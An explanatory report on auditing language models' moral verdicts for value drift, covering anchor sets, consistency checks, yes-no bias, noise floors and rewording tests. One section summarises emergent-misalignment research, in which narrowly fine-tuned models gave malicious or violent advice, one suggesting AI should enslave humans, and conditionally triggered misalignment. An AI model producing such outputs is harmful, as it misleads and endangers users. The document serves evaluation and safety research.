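# Testing AI moral judgments outside a fixed set of settled cases: consistency checks, generated dilemmas and version comparisons

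## What a fixed set of settled moral judgments leaves untested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, regularly answer moral questions. A reply usually states or implies a verdict, which is a moral judgment on one case, such as "wrong" or "permissible". Developers often change these models by training a released model further on new data, adapting it to a particular trade, or releasing a new version under the old name. After each change, a developer may want to know whether the model still gives the same verdicts.

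Value drift is a change in a model's moral verdicts, between versions or over time, that nobody chose or approved, whether the new verdicts are better or worse than the old ones. The obvious check for it is an anchor set, a fixed list of moral cases on which nearly everyone agrees. The developer records the accepted verdict for each case and tests whether every new version of the model still gives it.

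Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use the phrase more broadly in *Value Drifts*, for any shift in the values a model expresses over the course of training. They trained the same small Llama model separately on two popular instruction-following datasets and asked it about immigration during training. With WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and a chatbot, the average probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, while that of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15. A developer who chose between these datasets for convenience would therefore also affect the stance the model expresses on immigration.

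### Settled judgments as fixed points

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the standard form to the practice of testing moral theories against firm judgments about cases, which he called "considered" judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he required that the person judging be reasonably well informed, not be frightened or upset, and not stand to gain or lose by the answer. He also discarded judgments made with hesitation. The conviction that racial discrimination is unjust meets these conditions. If a moral principle permits racial discrimination, its defender must amend the principle or give up the conviction. Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which principles and judgments agree after both have been adjusted.

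Someone who updates a model can check the new version against the considered judgments, just as one would check a principle. The judgments then serve as a regression test, which in software engineering means rerunning old tests after a change to confirm that nothing has broken.

For Rawls, though, even the firmest convictions were only "provisional fixed points", which a person might abandon after hearing the arguments. A frozen list doesn't allow for such revision. When a model fails an anchor case, the developer learns that a verdict has changed but still has to ask whether the change was a mistake.

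The rule against hesitant judgments causes more trouble. Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence is no reason to dismiss a judgment before reflection has begun. An anchor set has to apply the rule even more strictly than Rawls did, because a case that divides people has no settled verdict to record. Rawls was sure about racial discrimination but much less sure about the just distribution of wealth, and a list of anchors will be full of cases like racial discrimination.

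Agreement on easy cases may not carry over to hard ones. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated reasoners who each start with a rule and meet cases one at a time. When the rule clashes with an intuition about a case, a reasoner can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the rule, or loosen how strictly the rule applies. Reasoners who started with much in common, such as their intuitions about cases or their rules, could still reach different equilibria. This shows that shared judgments about cases need not lead reasoners to the same rule, though the simulated agents are far simpler than a language model, so the result is weak evidence about any particular system.

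### What two anchors leave free

Suppose a model judges an act that harms animals by multiplying the number of animals harmed, N, by the weight it gives to each animal, w. It judges the act wrong when w × N exceeds 1. The anchor set has two cases. Harm to one animal, say in a useful medical experiment, has the settled verdict "permissible", and the same harm to a hundred animals has the settled verdict "wrong". An update then lowers w from 0.5 to 0.1.

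| Animals harmed (N) | Old version (w = 0.5) | New version (w = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anchor) | 0.5, permissible | 0.1, permissible |
| 2 | 1.0, permissible | 0.2, permissible |
| 3 | 1.5, wrong | 0.3, permissible |
| 10 | 5.0, wrong | 1.0, permissible |
| 11 | 5.5, wrong | 1.1, wrong |
| 100 (anchor) | 50, wrong | 10, wrong |

Both anchors pass even though every verdict from N = 3 to N = 10 has reversed and each animal now counts a fifth as much as before.

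The two anchors constrain the weight very loosely. The case with one animal requires w to be at most 1, and the case with a hundred requires it to be more than 0.01, so any value in that hundredfold range passes. An update that changed w from 1 to 0.0101 would still pass, even though it would reverse every verdict from N = 2 to N = 99.

More anchors would narrow the range. A case at N = 5 with the verdict "wrong" requires w above 0.2 and would have detected the update. But someone would first have to settle the verdict at N = 5, where people disagree. People agree most easily on cases far from the threshold, and those verdicts are the last to change when a weight moves, so adding more of these easy cases helps very little.

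Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, produced a reversal of this sort in a small artificial model. The model chooses between a workshop that would help more people and one that the organisers have committed to. It scores each workshop by the number of people helped plus a weight for any commitment. Training set that weight at about 12 for an ordinary promise and about 24 for a formal pledge. Ji then cut the weight of an ordinary promise to 2.5 and left the weight of a formal pledge unchanged. Where breaking the promise would help only one or two more people, the model kept it in 91.7% of cases, as before. Where breaking it would help three to six more, the share of cases in which the model chose the larger group rose from 8.3% to 100%. Choices about formal pledges and accuracy on factual questions about the workshops did not change. An anchor set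 made up of small-gap cases and formal pledges would therefore have shown no new failures. Ji made the edit deliberately, in a model whose design exposes the weight, so the experiment does not show how often an ordinary update causes such a reversal.

### Narrow training and unrelated behaviour

An update meant only to improve a model's coding skills may also change its moral judgments, so a light check is not enough. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives the general reason: an update alters the model's parameters, and a change in parameters can change behaviour anywhere. The best-known evidence is an effect that Jan Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the press release for their paper in *Nature*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished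 model further) on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks so that it would write code with security holes. The fine-tuned model did so over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as malicious or violent advice, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans.

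Insecure code is one of many triggers for emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced it by training models on wrong advice about subjects from health to car maintenance, and through reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. When they mixed good and bad data, it was enough for a quarter of the health advice examples to be bad, compared with three quarters of the code examples. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, produced it with 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. Across three sizes of GPT-4.1, this training raised average harmfulness from 0.07 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code.

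It is less clear how far retraining can undo the damage. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of the misalignment they measured with a few hundred correct examples. In the trivia experiment, retraining on the right answers brought harmfulness down only to 0.43. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because Vaugrante and colleagues counted the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt.

Training data can also cause misalignment without looking harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on false but innocuous answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, graded from slightly wrong to nonsensical. The lower the probability the original model had assigned to the false answers, the more misaligned it became after training. In mathematics, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst.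 They found the same relationship when they implanted single false facts, which is closer to how developers refresh a model's knowledge. A standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any of these false-fact datasets. Screening the data for an update therefore does not replace testing the updated model.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. The fine-tuned models tended to behave more harmfully on prompts closer to that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Anchors on subjects far from the fine-tuning data are therefore the least likely to reveal its effects.

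Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a starker example of this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but when the prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. After fine-tuning on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, misalignment on the standard questions stayed below 0.4%, even when nine tenths of the data was insecure code. Instructing the model to answer in the form of code raised the rate to 25%.

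Those standard questions are a fixed list of eight. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested how much such a list misses. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, with about 400 test items for each. Scores on the eight questions tracked the overall size of the change in behaviour well, but were much worse at showing which kinds of behaviour had changed. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code produced a score of zero on the eight questions but raised discrimination by 18% of the maximum possible increase. Training on one set of wrong mathematics also produced a score of zero but raised deception by 31% on the same measure.

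Domingues and colleagues also found that the average shift varied widely between models. On a scale where 1 is the worst attainable, it was 0.565 for one model and 0.001 for another, possibly because the training method reached fewer of the second model's components. Almost all of this work used deliberately bad data and counted crude misconduct, which is very different from a changed verdict on a hard case. When Wang and colleagues trained models on ordinary human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only in those that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. The experiments show that training in one area can change behaviour in another and that a short fixed list can miss the change, but they don't measure how often routine updates change moral verdicts.

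### Testing without a correct answer

The cases between the anchors, such as N = 5, are harder to test because the tester has no agreed verdict to compare with the model's. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, an oracle being a means of determining whether an output is correct. They usually get around it with metamorphic testing, which checks how the outputs for related inputs relate to each other. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Its answer was no for one wording and yes for a paraphrase. The tester can know that at least one answer is wrong without knowing which.

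Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the idea in general form. Let f be the model and x₁, x₂, … a group of inputs. Choose a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between outputs, such that whenever P holds of the inputs, Q must hold of the correct answers, whatever those are. The model is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

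P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

If P is true of the model's inputs, Q must be true of its outputs. A single counterexample shows that the model is inconsistent. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. In the animal example, P can be "the second case is the same as the first except that it harms more animals", and Q can be "if the first verdict is 'wrong', so is the second". A model that condemned harm to five animals but allowed the same harm to eight would break this rule, and a tester could detect this without deciding whether either harm is wrong.

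Such checks find faults even in very strong systems. Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored 200,000 chess positions without pawns, which does not change who is winning, and gave them to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), its evaluations of the same position differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a task closer to moral judgment, GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

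A violation shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. The definition also assumes that a correct answer exists, even if nobody knows it. That assumption is safe for chess, but philosophers dispute it for ethics. A tester who doubts it can interpret a violation more weakly, as showing that no moral view that accepts the rule could endorse both verdicts. Testers also need to choose P carefully, because two descriptions that look equivalent may differ in a way that matters. Cho and colleagues examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults.

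An audit can use three kinds of method to test a model beyond the fixed set of settled cases. Consistency checks compare one model's verdicts on related cases, such as two wordings of a dilemma or several dilemmas whose verdicts must be consistent with each other. Case generation uses a model or a program to write new dilemmas for testing, with no verdict attached, or to search for dilemmas on which the tested model's verdict is unstable. Version comparison gives the same new cases to the old and new models and counts how many verdicts reverse, after allowing for how often an unchanged model gives different verdicts on the same case.

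## Reading a model's moral verdict and measuring its noise

Consistency checks, generated cases and version comparisons all use recorded verdicts. A tester usually gets a verdict by describing a case and asking for a short answer. That answer depends on how the model judges the case, the form of the question, and chance, because a chatbot normally picks its words partly at random. A tester who ignores form and chance may report value drift when no moral judgment has changed, or miss real drift.

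### The yes-no bias

Suppose someone asks a model "Do you approve of this?" and then, in a fresh conversation, "Do you oppose this?" A model with a settled view should answer yes to one question and no to the other. Many models answer no to both, and some answer yes to both. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) documented this yes-no bias in realistic moral dilemmas. The researchers first gave four language models and 285 people 13 dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The models leaned towards "no", and rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. Rephrasing changed people's answers much less.

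The researchers later used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They asked people and the four models both about doing something and about not doing it. According to 404 Media, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. If the question is always "Should I act?", a tester can't tell a bias toward "no" from a bias toward doing nothing. In a final experiment, Cheung and colleagues found both biases in the version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned as a chatbot and neither in the version without that training. So an update to the chatbot training could change a model's answers to yes/no questions even if its moral judgment of every case stayed the same.

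### Separating the judgment from the form

When a model answers "yes", it affirms what the question proposes, uses a particular word, and often picks the option printed first. Asking the opposite question shows that something other than the judgment affected the answer, but doesn't show which of the three was responsible. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, built a set of question forms that varies them independently.

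Huang ran it on 20 established dilemmas about sacrificing some people for others, failing to act, redistribution and assisted dying. In each, one option breaks a moral rule for the greater good (the cost-benefit option) and the other follows the rule. The test covered ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families at various reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. They answered 1.35 million questions, each in a fresh conversation. Some models refused to discuss two veterinary dilemmas, so the main results cover 18.

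The first instrument is a graded ruler, which involves no yes or no. Huang asked how morally acceptable each course was, on a scale from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, and varied the wording and which end of the scale meant "acceptable". That gives 12 versions for each course. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the model's stance on a dilemma is

θ = (average rating of the cost-benefit course) − (average rating of the rule course).

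Ratings of 0.7 and 0.4 give a stance of θ = 0.3, and equal ratings give θ = 0. Estimates of θ from equivalent forms typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, whereas changing the form of a yes/no question could shift answers by as much as 0.9 on a scale with the same limits. Huang uses the ratings as a reference because they vary less between forms, though this consistency does not make them free of bias.

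The second instrument is the flip pair, two questions that pose the same decision but differ in one feature of the answer. Take the answer word as the feature. Let p₊ be the probability that the model chooses the cost-benefit course when "yes" stands for it, as in "Do you approve?" Let p₋ be the probability that it chooses the same course when "no" stands for it, as in "Do you oppose?" Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

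A pull towards "yes" raises p₊ and lowers p₋, so it tends to cancel in z, which estimates the model's stance. The stance moves p₊ and p₋ in the same direction, so it cancels in b, which measures the pull.

In an invented example, a doctor could break one patient's confidence to warn several other people of an infection. Asked whether it approves, a model says yes 30% of the time, so p₊ = 0.3. Asked whether it opposes, it says no 80% of the time, so p₋ = 0.8. This gives z = 0.1, a slight lean in favour of breaking the confidence, and b = −0.5, a strong tendency to answer "no". A tester who asked only the first question would report that the model was against breaking the confidence, while one who asked only the second would report that it was in favour.

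Huang asked each pair twice, once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" first, to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. The word effect is half the sum of the two values of b, and the position effect is half their difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off, b was −0.91 with "yes" first, and Huang's figures imply about −0.48 with "no" first. The word effect was therefore −0.70, and the position effect was −0.21, which favoured whichever option came last.

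Even then, the effect of the word "yes" can't be separated from the effect of affirming. Huang therefore replaced the words with neutral labels, telling the model, for instance, to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. Varying the verb, the meaning of the letters and the printed order gives eight forms. Averages over different halves of these forms show the model's stance, how much the letter and its position each influence the answer, and what Huang calls verdict attachment, a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes, regardless of which letter means "yes". A model with strong verdict attachment says both that it approves of an act and that it opposes it.

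### How a balanced audit can pass the wrong model

Balancing "approve" against "oppose" and "yes" first against "no" first can still miss a model's verdict attachment. By that check, Sonnet 4.5 was the worst configuration Huang tested, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna with no reasoning was among the best. With neutral labels, however, Luna had the largest verdict attachment of all, +0.42, while Sonnet 4.5's was close to zero. Luna's attachment also appeared with numerals, plus and minus signs and other labels, at every reasoning setting. The yes/no form missed it because it combines the word and the affirmation in a single term, which can be small even when its parts are not.

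But the result depends on how the tester writes the opposite question. Huang originally changed a single word, "approve" to "oppose". In a follow-up on three configurations, Huang instead replaced the whole question with one about the opposite course of action, which is closer to what Cheung and colleagues did. In the table, negative values mean a pull towards "no" or towards the option printed last.

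| Pull (−1 to +1) | Sonnet 4.5, one word changed | Sonnet 4.5, whole question changed | Luna, one word changed | Luna, whole question changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, with "yes" printed first | −0.91 | −0.96 | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Answer word | −0.70 | −0.85 | −0.03 | −0.29 |
| Position | −0.21 | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Affirmative verdict (letters A and B) | +0.04 | −0.07 | +0.42 | +0.13 |

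When the whole question was changed, Luna's verdict attachment was no longer distinguishable from zero, and a pull towards "no" appeared that an ordinary balanced audit would have caught. The +0.42 therefore describes Luna's answers to one pair of verbs, not a fixed trait of the model. Sonnet 4.5's figures also need some caution, because the scoring rule could not read the format of many of its answers. But the contrast shows that an audit that reverses the question in only one way can miss a bias that another way reveals.

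### Why the bias appears on close cases

The pull of the answer form matters most where the model is nearly undecided. Huang modelled this with the logistic function σ, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s).

Here m is the strength of the pull and s describes how gradually the answer shifts from one course to the other as the stance changes. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.2, the formula gives p₊ = 0.73 and p₋ = 0.27 at a tie (θ = 0), so b = 0.46. At θ = 0.9 it gives 0.996 and 0.971, and b is below 0.03. The pull is equally strong in both cases, but it has little effect in the second because the model is so far from a tie. Under this formula z always has the same sign as θ, so the balanced average favors the same course as the model's stance even when the two single answers contradict each other.

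An anchor set consists of cases far from the tie, the point where a model favors neither verdict. A tester would find very little yes-no bias on these cases, even if the model's answers to the cases between the anchors depend heavily on the wording.

A small average bias is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how close the cases were. GPT-5.4-mini with no reasoning had almost no word pull even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close to a tie for it, and this is fairly good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small total, but only three dilemmas were close to a tie for it, and in the fitted model the total came from two large pulls in opposite directions.

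Huang also tested whether such a fit carries over to unseen cases. The fit for Claude Haiku 4.5, based on the original dilemmas, predicted an average word pull of −0.44 on ten new ones, and the observed value was −0.49. It predicted individual dilemmas poorly, with a correlation of 0.20. An auditor can thus estimate the average bias in a model's yes/no answers on similar new cases, but still has to measure each case to learn which verdicts the bias affects.

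### Free text and a judge model

Another way to avoid bias from answer labels and words is not to offer any. Huang described each dilemma and its two courses of action, and asked the model to state its decision in its own words. A judge model (a language model that classifies another model's answers) then recorded whether the answer committed to the cost-benefit course, the rule course or neither. The judge's task did not include making its own moral assessment.

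Huang used judges from two model families on 23,035 answers from 21 configurations. Both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of the answers. Where both scored an answer, they agreed 99.3% of the time, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the answer committed to a course at all. Huang also read 120 difficult cases blind, and almost always matched the judges on the direction of a commitment but agreed with them only 88% and 78% of the time on whether there was one. The stances from free text also correlated well with the graded ruler (a median of 0.87), which suggests that both measure the same underlying judgment.

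The rate of commitment is high partly because the prompts pressed for a decision. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of abstract values and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Each model gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. For one large Llama model, the correlation between its stated ranking of values and its forced choices in concrete dilemmas was about 0.2. Leaving out the neutral comparisons raised it to about 0.7, apparently because many of the forced comparisons had been adding noise.

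Allowing neutral answers also has a drawback. When Mahajan and colleagues also allowed them in the dilemmas, many models gave so few decisive answers that the correlation fell to around zero or below. Forced choice gives the auditor a verdict on every case, including those where the model has no firm view. Allowing neutral answers shows which cases those are but leaves fewer verdicts to compare. By using both formats on at least a sample of cases, the auditor can mark the verdicts that appear only when the model has to choose.

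Free text also resembles ordinary use more closely than a questionnaire does. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models a standard questionnaire about moral values and then asked them for advice on realistic dilemmas involving the same values. The questionnaire scores did not match the advice. An auditor who cares about a model's advice should therefore collect verdicts from its answers to requests for advice.

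### The noise floor

Even with the question fixed, a model may change its answer from one run to the next. The noise floor is how often an unchanged model disagrees with itself when someone asks it the same thing again. Suppose a model gives its usual verdict with probability p and the opposite verdict otherwise. Two runs disagree when exactly one of them produces the usual verdict, which has probability

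2p(1 − p).

A model that gives its usual verdict 95% of the time (p = 0.95) gives different verdicts on 9.5% of repeated pairs (2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095), nearly twice the 5% one might expect.

Taking the majority verdict of several runs lowers the figure, though how much it helps depends on the case.

| Chance of the usual verdict | Two single runs disagree | Two majorities of three disagree | Two majorities of five disagree |
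|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 32% | 18.6% | 10.9% |
| 60% | 48% | 45.6% | 43.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Taking the majority verdict across repeated runs reduces noise when the model already favors one verdict fairly consistently. It helps little when the runs are nearly tied, and the share of runs giving each verdict is then more informative than a single "wrong" or "permissible".

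The formula applies to one case at a time. If a model is perfectly consistent on 90 cases and answers the other 10 at random, it gives its usual verdict 95% of the time on average, but its noise floor over the whole set is 5%, not the 9.5% the formula would give for that average. The auditor therefore has to measure disagreement case by case and then average it. If ten runs of a case produce eight verdicts of "wrong" and two of "permissible", 8 × 2 = 16 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, or 36%.

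Real models can be very noisy on some cases and steady on others. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 requests to each of two older OpenAI models about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7%, gave no clear answer 26.1% of the time and refused the rest. With more than two outcomes, the chance that two answers disagree is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, or about 67% for GPT-4o. For o1-mini, which said yes 99.2% of the time, it is under 2%. On the related question of whether to push a man off a footbridge, o1-mini's figure rises to 69% and GPT-4o's falls to 20%, so a noise floor measured on one dilemma can't be used for another.

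Huang measured repeat agreement on newer models by sending thousands of identical prompts again after days or weeks.

| Model | Time between runs | Same answer | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | four weeks | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | two weeks | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3 to 14 days | 85.6% | 14.4% |

A change in the model during the interval could explain some of the disagreement. This looks unlikely for Luna, because its verdicts changed at least as often on prompts repeated after about three days as on those repeated after about two weeks. Its average stance over all the dilemmas also moved by only 0.001. The individual verdicts were noisy but the errors balanced out, so an auditor could trust a change in Luna's average much more than a reversal on any single case.

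A model can repeat a distorted verdict very reliably, so a low noise floor does not mean that its verdicts are sound. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest noise of the three but the largest yes-no bias of any configuration in the study. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reports an extreme case with GPT-3.5. Over about a thousand runs, the model described itself as "strongly conservative" 99.6% of the time. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, it described itself as "strongly liberal" 99.3% of the time, because it nearly always chose the last option. On Huang's graded ruler, too, chance accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between forms in the median configuration. After a certain number of repeats, an auditor learns more by asking the question in a new form than by repeating the old one.

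The number of runs each case needs depends on the purpose. Two runs per case are enough to estimate the noise floor of a large set. With 1,000 independent cases and a true floor of 9.5%, the margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points. But two runs give very little information about any one case. If a model gives its usual verdict 95% of the time, ten runs will all agree about 60% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

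### Drift under an unchanged model name

Measuring noise requires an unchanged model, which a model's name does not guarantee. According to Anthropic's documentation, the name Claude Sonnet 4.6 refers to a snapshot with fixed weights and configuration. The surrounding software, such as the request router and the safety classifiers, can still change. Huang compared Sonnet 4.6's answers to matched questions sent through the same channel in June and August 2026. With reasoning off, the measured effect of answer order shrank from −0.176 to −0.091, while the effect of switching between "approve" and "oppose" stayed at −0.273. At the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned before 59% of its answers in June and before none in August. By August, it had also begun to refuse the two veterinary dilemmas.

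The fall in the order effect was measured on only 11 matched groups of questions, so its size is uncertain, although two larger comparisons showed a similar fall. Huang could not identify the cause and found no announcement of a change. Apart from the refusals, these were changes in how the model answers, and they don't show that its moral stance changed. But an auditor who had used June's answers as the baseline for a new version tested in August could have mistaken these changes for effects of the new version.

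### Settings to fix and record

The auditor should choose the answer format before testing starts and keep it the same for every version. Having a judge model classify free-text answers avoids bias from answer words and labels, provided that the auditor also fixes the judge and its instructions and allows "no clear commitment" as a result. If the audit needs forced choices, the auditor should balance the order of the options and which label each one gets, and reverse the question in more than one way. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" can change moral verdicts, so the record should contain the exact prompts. It should also include the number of repeats per case and every individual answer, because a majority verdict alone doesn't show how evenly the answers were split.

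The auditor should record how much reasoning each answer actually involved, as well as the name of the reasoning setting. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of Huang's calls, and with a budget of 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it used a median of seven tokens. When models did reason at length, their answers often changed. For example, Sonnet 4.5's total pull with "yes" printed first shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. Luna's total pull hardly changed as its reasoning setting rose, although its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

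The software used to reach a model can also affect its verdicts. By default, Anthropic's command-line program adds a software-engineering prompt of more than 17,000 characters to the user's request. When Huang used a program of this kind to reach Gemini 3 Flash, the model's stances differed by an average of 0.335 from its stances under direct access, though the difference in dates may explain part of the gap. Testers can avoid this problem by accessing the model directly and recording the settings.

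The auditor should date every answer and repeat part of the old test alongside the new one to see whether the baseline has changed. Huang collected the answers one question form at a time, so a change over time would look the same as a difference between forms. This made it nearly impossible to check afterwards for drift within a configuration. Huang recommends that later studies mix the forms across the whole collection period.

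## Checking whether rewording changes the verdict

If a model judges an act wrong, it should normally still judge it wrong when the description is reworded. In the simplest consistency check, an auditor presents each case in several versions that ought to receive the same verdict and counts the flips, meaning changes of verdict between two versions of a case.

### From seed cases to flips

The auditor first chooses seed cases, the dilemmas that will be reworded. These should include some on which the model is nearly undecided, since wording has the most effect there. A person or a language model then writes variants of each seed, changing only things that should not matter morally, such as the sentence structure, the day of the week or the language. People or judge models compare each variant with its seed and discard any that alter the case itself. They should do this before anyone sees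 the tested model's verdicts, or they may be tempted to explain the flips away. Finally, the auditor gives the model the seeds and variants with the same question and answer format, counts the flips and subtracts the noise floor.

The subtraction takes some care. Take the earlier example of the doctor who could break a patient's confidence, and suppose a model calls this permissible in 80% of runs. Two runs of the original text then disagree 32% of the time. More generally, let p be the share of runs in which the original gets the verdict "permissible" and r the share for a variant. One run of each will disagree with probability p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r. The variant has a noise floor of its own, so the auditor subtracts the average of the two floors, which leaves

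p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r − ½[2p(1 − p) + 2r(1 − r)] = (p − r)².

This excess is zero only when the new wording leaves the share unchanged.

| Version of the case | Runs with "permissible" | Disagreement with the original | Average noise floor | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 32% | 32% | 0 points |
| Day of the week changed | 70% | 38% | 37% | 1 point |
| Retold in the third person | 30% | 62% | 37% | 25 points |
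| Sentence about the weather added | 100% | 20% | 16% | 4 points |

An auditor who ran each text once would have a 38% chance of seeing a flip after the change of weekday, almost all of it due to noise. Adding the weather sentence made the model certain, so that version disagrees with the original less often than the original disagrees with itself. Subtracting only the original's floor would give −12 points and hide this effect. The excess is most useful as an average over many cases, while for a single case the two shares (80% and 30%, for example) are easier to interpret.

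Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) developed an early measure of this kind in *SaGE*. They had a language model paraphrase each of 10,000 moral questions five times, and put the paraphrases to 11 models. They then derived a "rule of thumb" about right and wrong from each answer and measured how similar the rules were in meaning. Two answers with the same verdict can lower the score by suggesting different rules, so it doesn't measure how often verdicts change. Higher scores mean more consistent answers. The best model reached 0.681, and GPT-4 scored lower than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models have since replaced all 11 that were tested.

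### Everyday dilemmas in eleven variants

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports the largest test of rewording. It used 2,939 dilemmas posted between January and March 2025 on the same Reddit forum for everyday conflicts that Cheung and colleagues used. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eleven variants of each dilemma. Three made surface edits by removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant one. Two changed the point of view, by retelling the story in the third person or by keeping the first person but removing the forum's jargon. The other six added a persuasion cue, such as a remark that the narrator's friends agree with them.

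Two reviewers checked 100 of the variants. Both found that all 100 preserved the core conflict, and 94% passed all the checks. The reviewers agreed much less about whether a variant contained unintended changes. One flagged such changes in 19 variants and the other in 8, and their rate of agreement implies that both flagged only one of the same variants.

Four models then gave 129,156 judgments on the variants, choosing from five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared each judgment with the same model's most common verdict over three runs of the original.

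| Model | Flips after surface edits | Flips after point-of-view changes | Flips after persuasion cues | Originals without three identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

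Newer models have superseded all four, so we can learn little about current systems from the rates, but more from the pattern of flips. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Across all variants, 58% of flips moved the narrator from blamed to cleared or the reverse, so most flips would have changed the advice a user received.

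Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the last column as the noise floor and conclude that surface edits change verdicts little more often than chance would. But that column counts an original as unstable if any one of its three runs differs, whereas they ran each variant once and compared the result with the majority verdict from the original's three runs. When a model wavers between two verdicts, a single run differs from the majority of three others only one third to two thirds as often as three runs disagree with each other. The comparable noise floor is therefore roughly 3% to 5.5%, so the surface edits probably did change a few verdicts. For GPT-4.1, the flip rate for surface edits exceeded even the unadjusted noise floor.

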